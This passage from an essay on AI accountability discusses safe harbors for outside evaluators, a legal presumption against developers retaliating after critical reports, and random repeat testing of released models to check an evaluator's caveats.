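Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which many speakers supported "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for outside evaluators. A safe harbor can stop a developer from suing a researcher who tests a public product in good faith, or from closing the researcher's account. Tarn needs a different kind of protection, because Norwell can punish it by not inviting it back.

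A law could forbid developers from reducing an evaluator's access because of its findings. A developer's motive would be hard to prove, since it could always cite cost, security or a change of priorities. The law could therefore presume retaliation if a developer cut an evaluator's access within a year of a critical report, unless the developer showed otherwise. This might encourage a weak evaluator to publish criticism shortly before its contract ended, so the presumption would have to be easy to rebut with evidence of poor work.

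Regulators could also copy the repeat measurements from Gujarat by choosing a few released models at random each year and having a second team test the same checkpoints with more time and deeper access. If the second team found the higher scores Tarn had predicted, Tarn's next caveat would deserve more weight. If it repeatedly found no higher scores, that record would give a court a better reason to discount Tarn's warnings than any list of its funders would.
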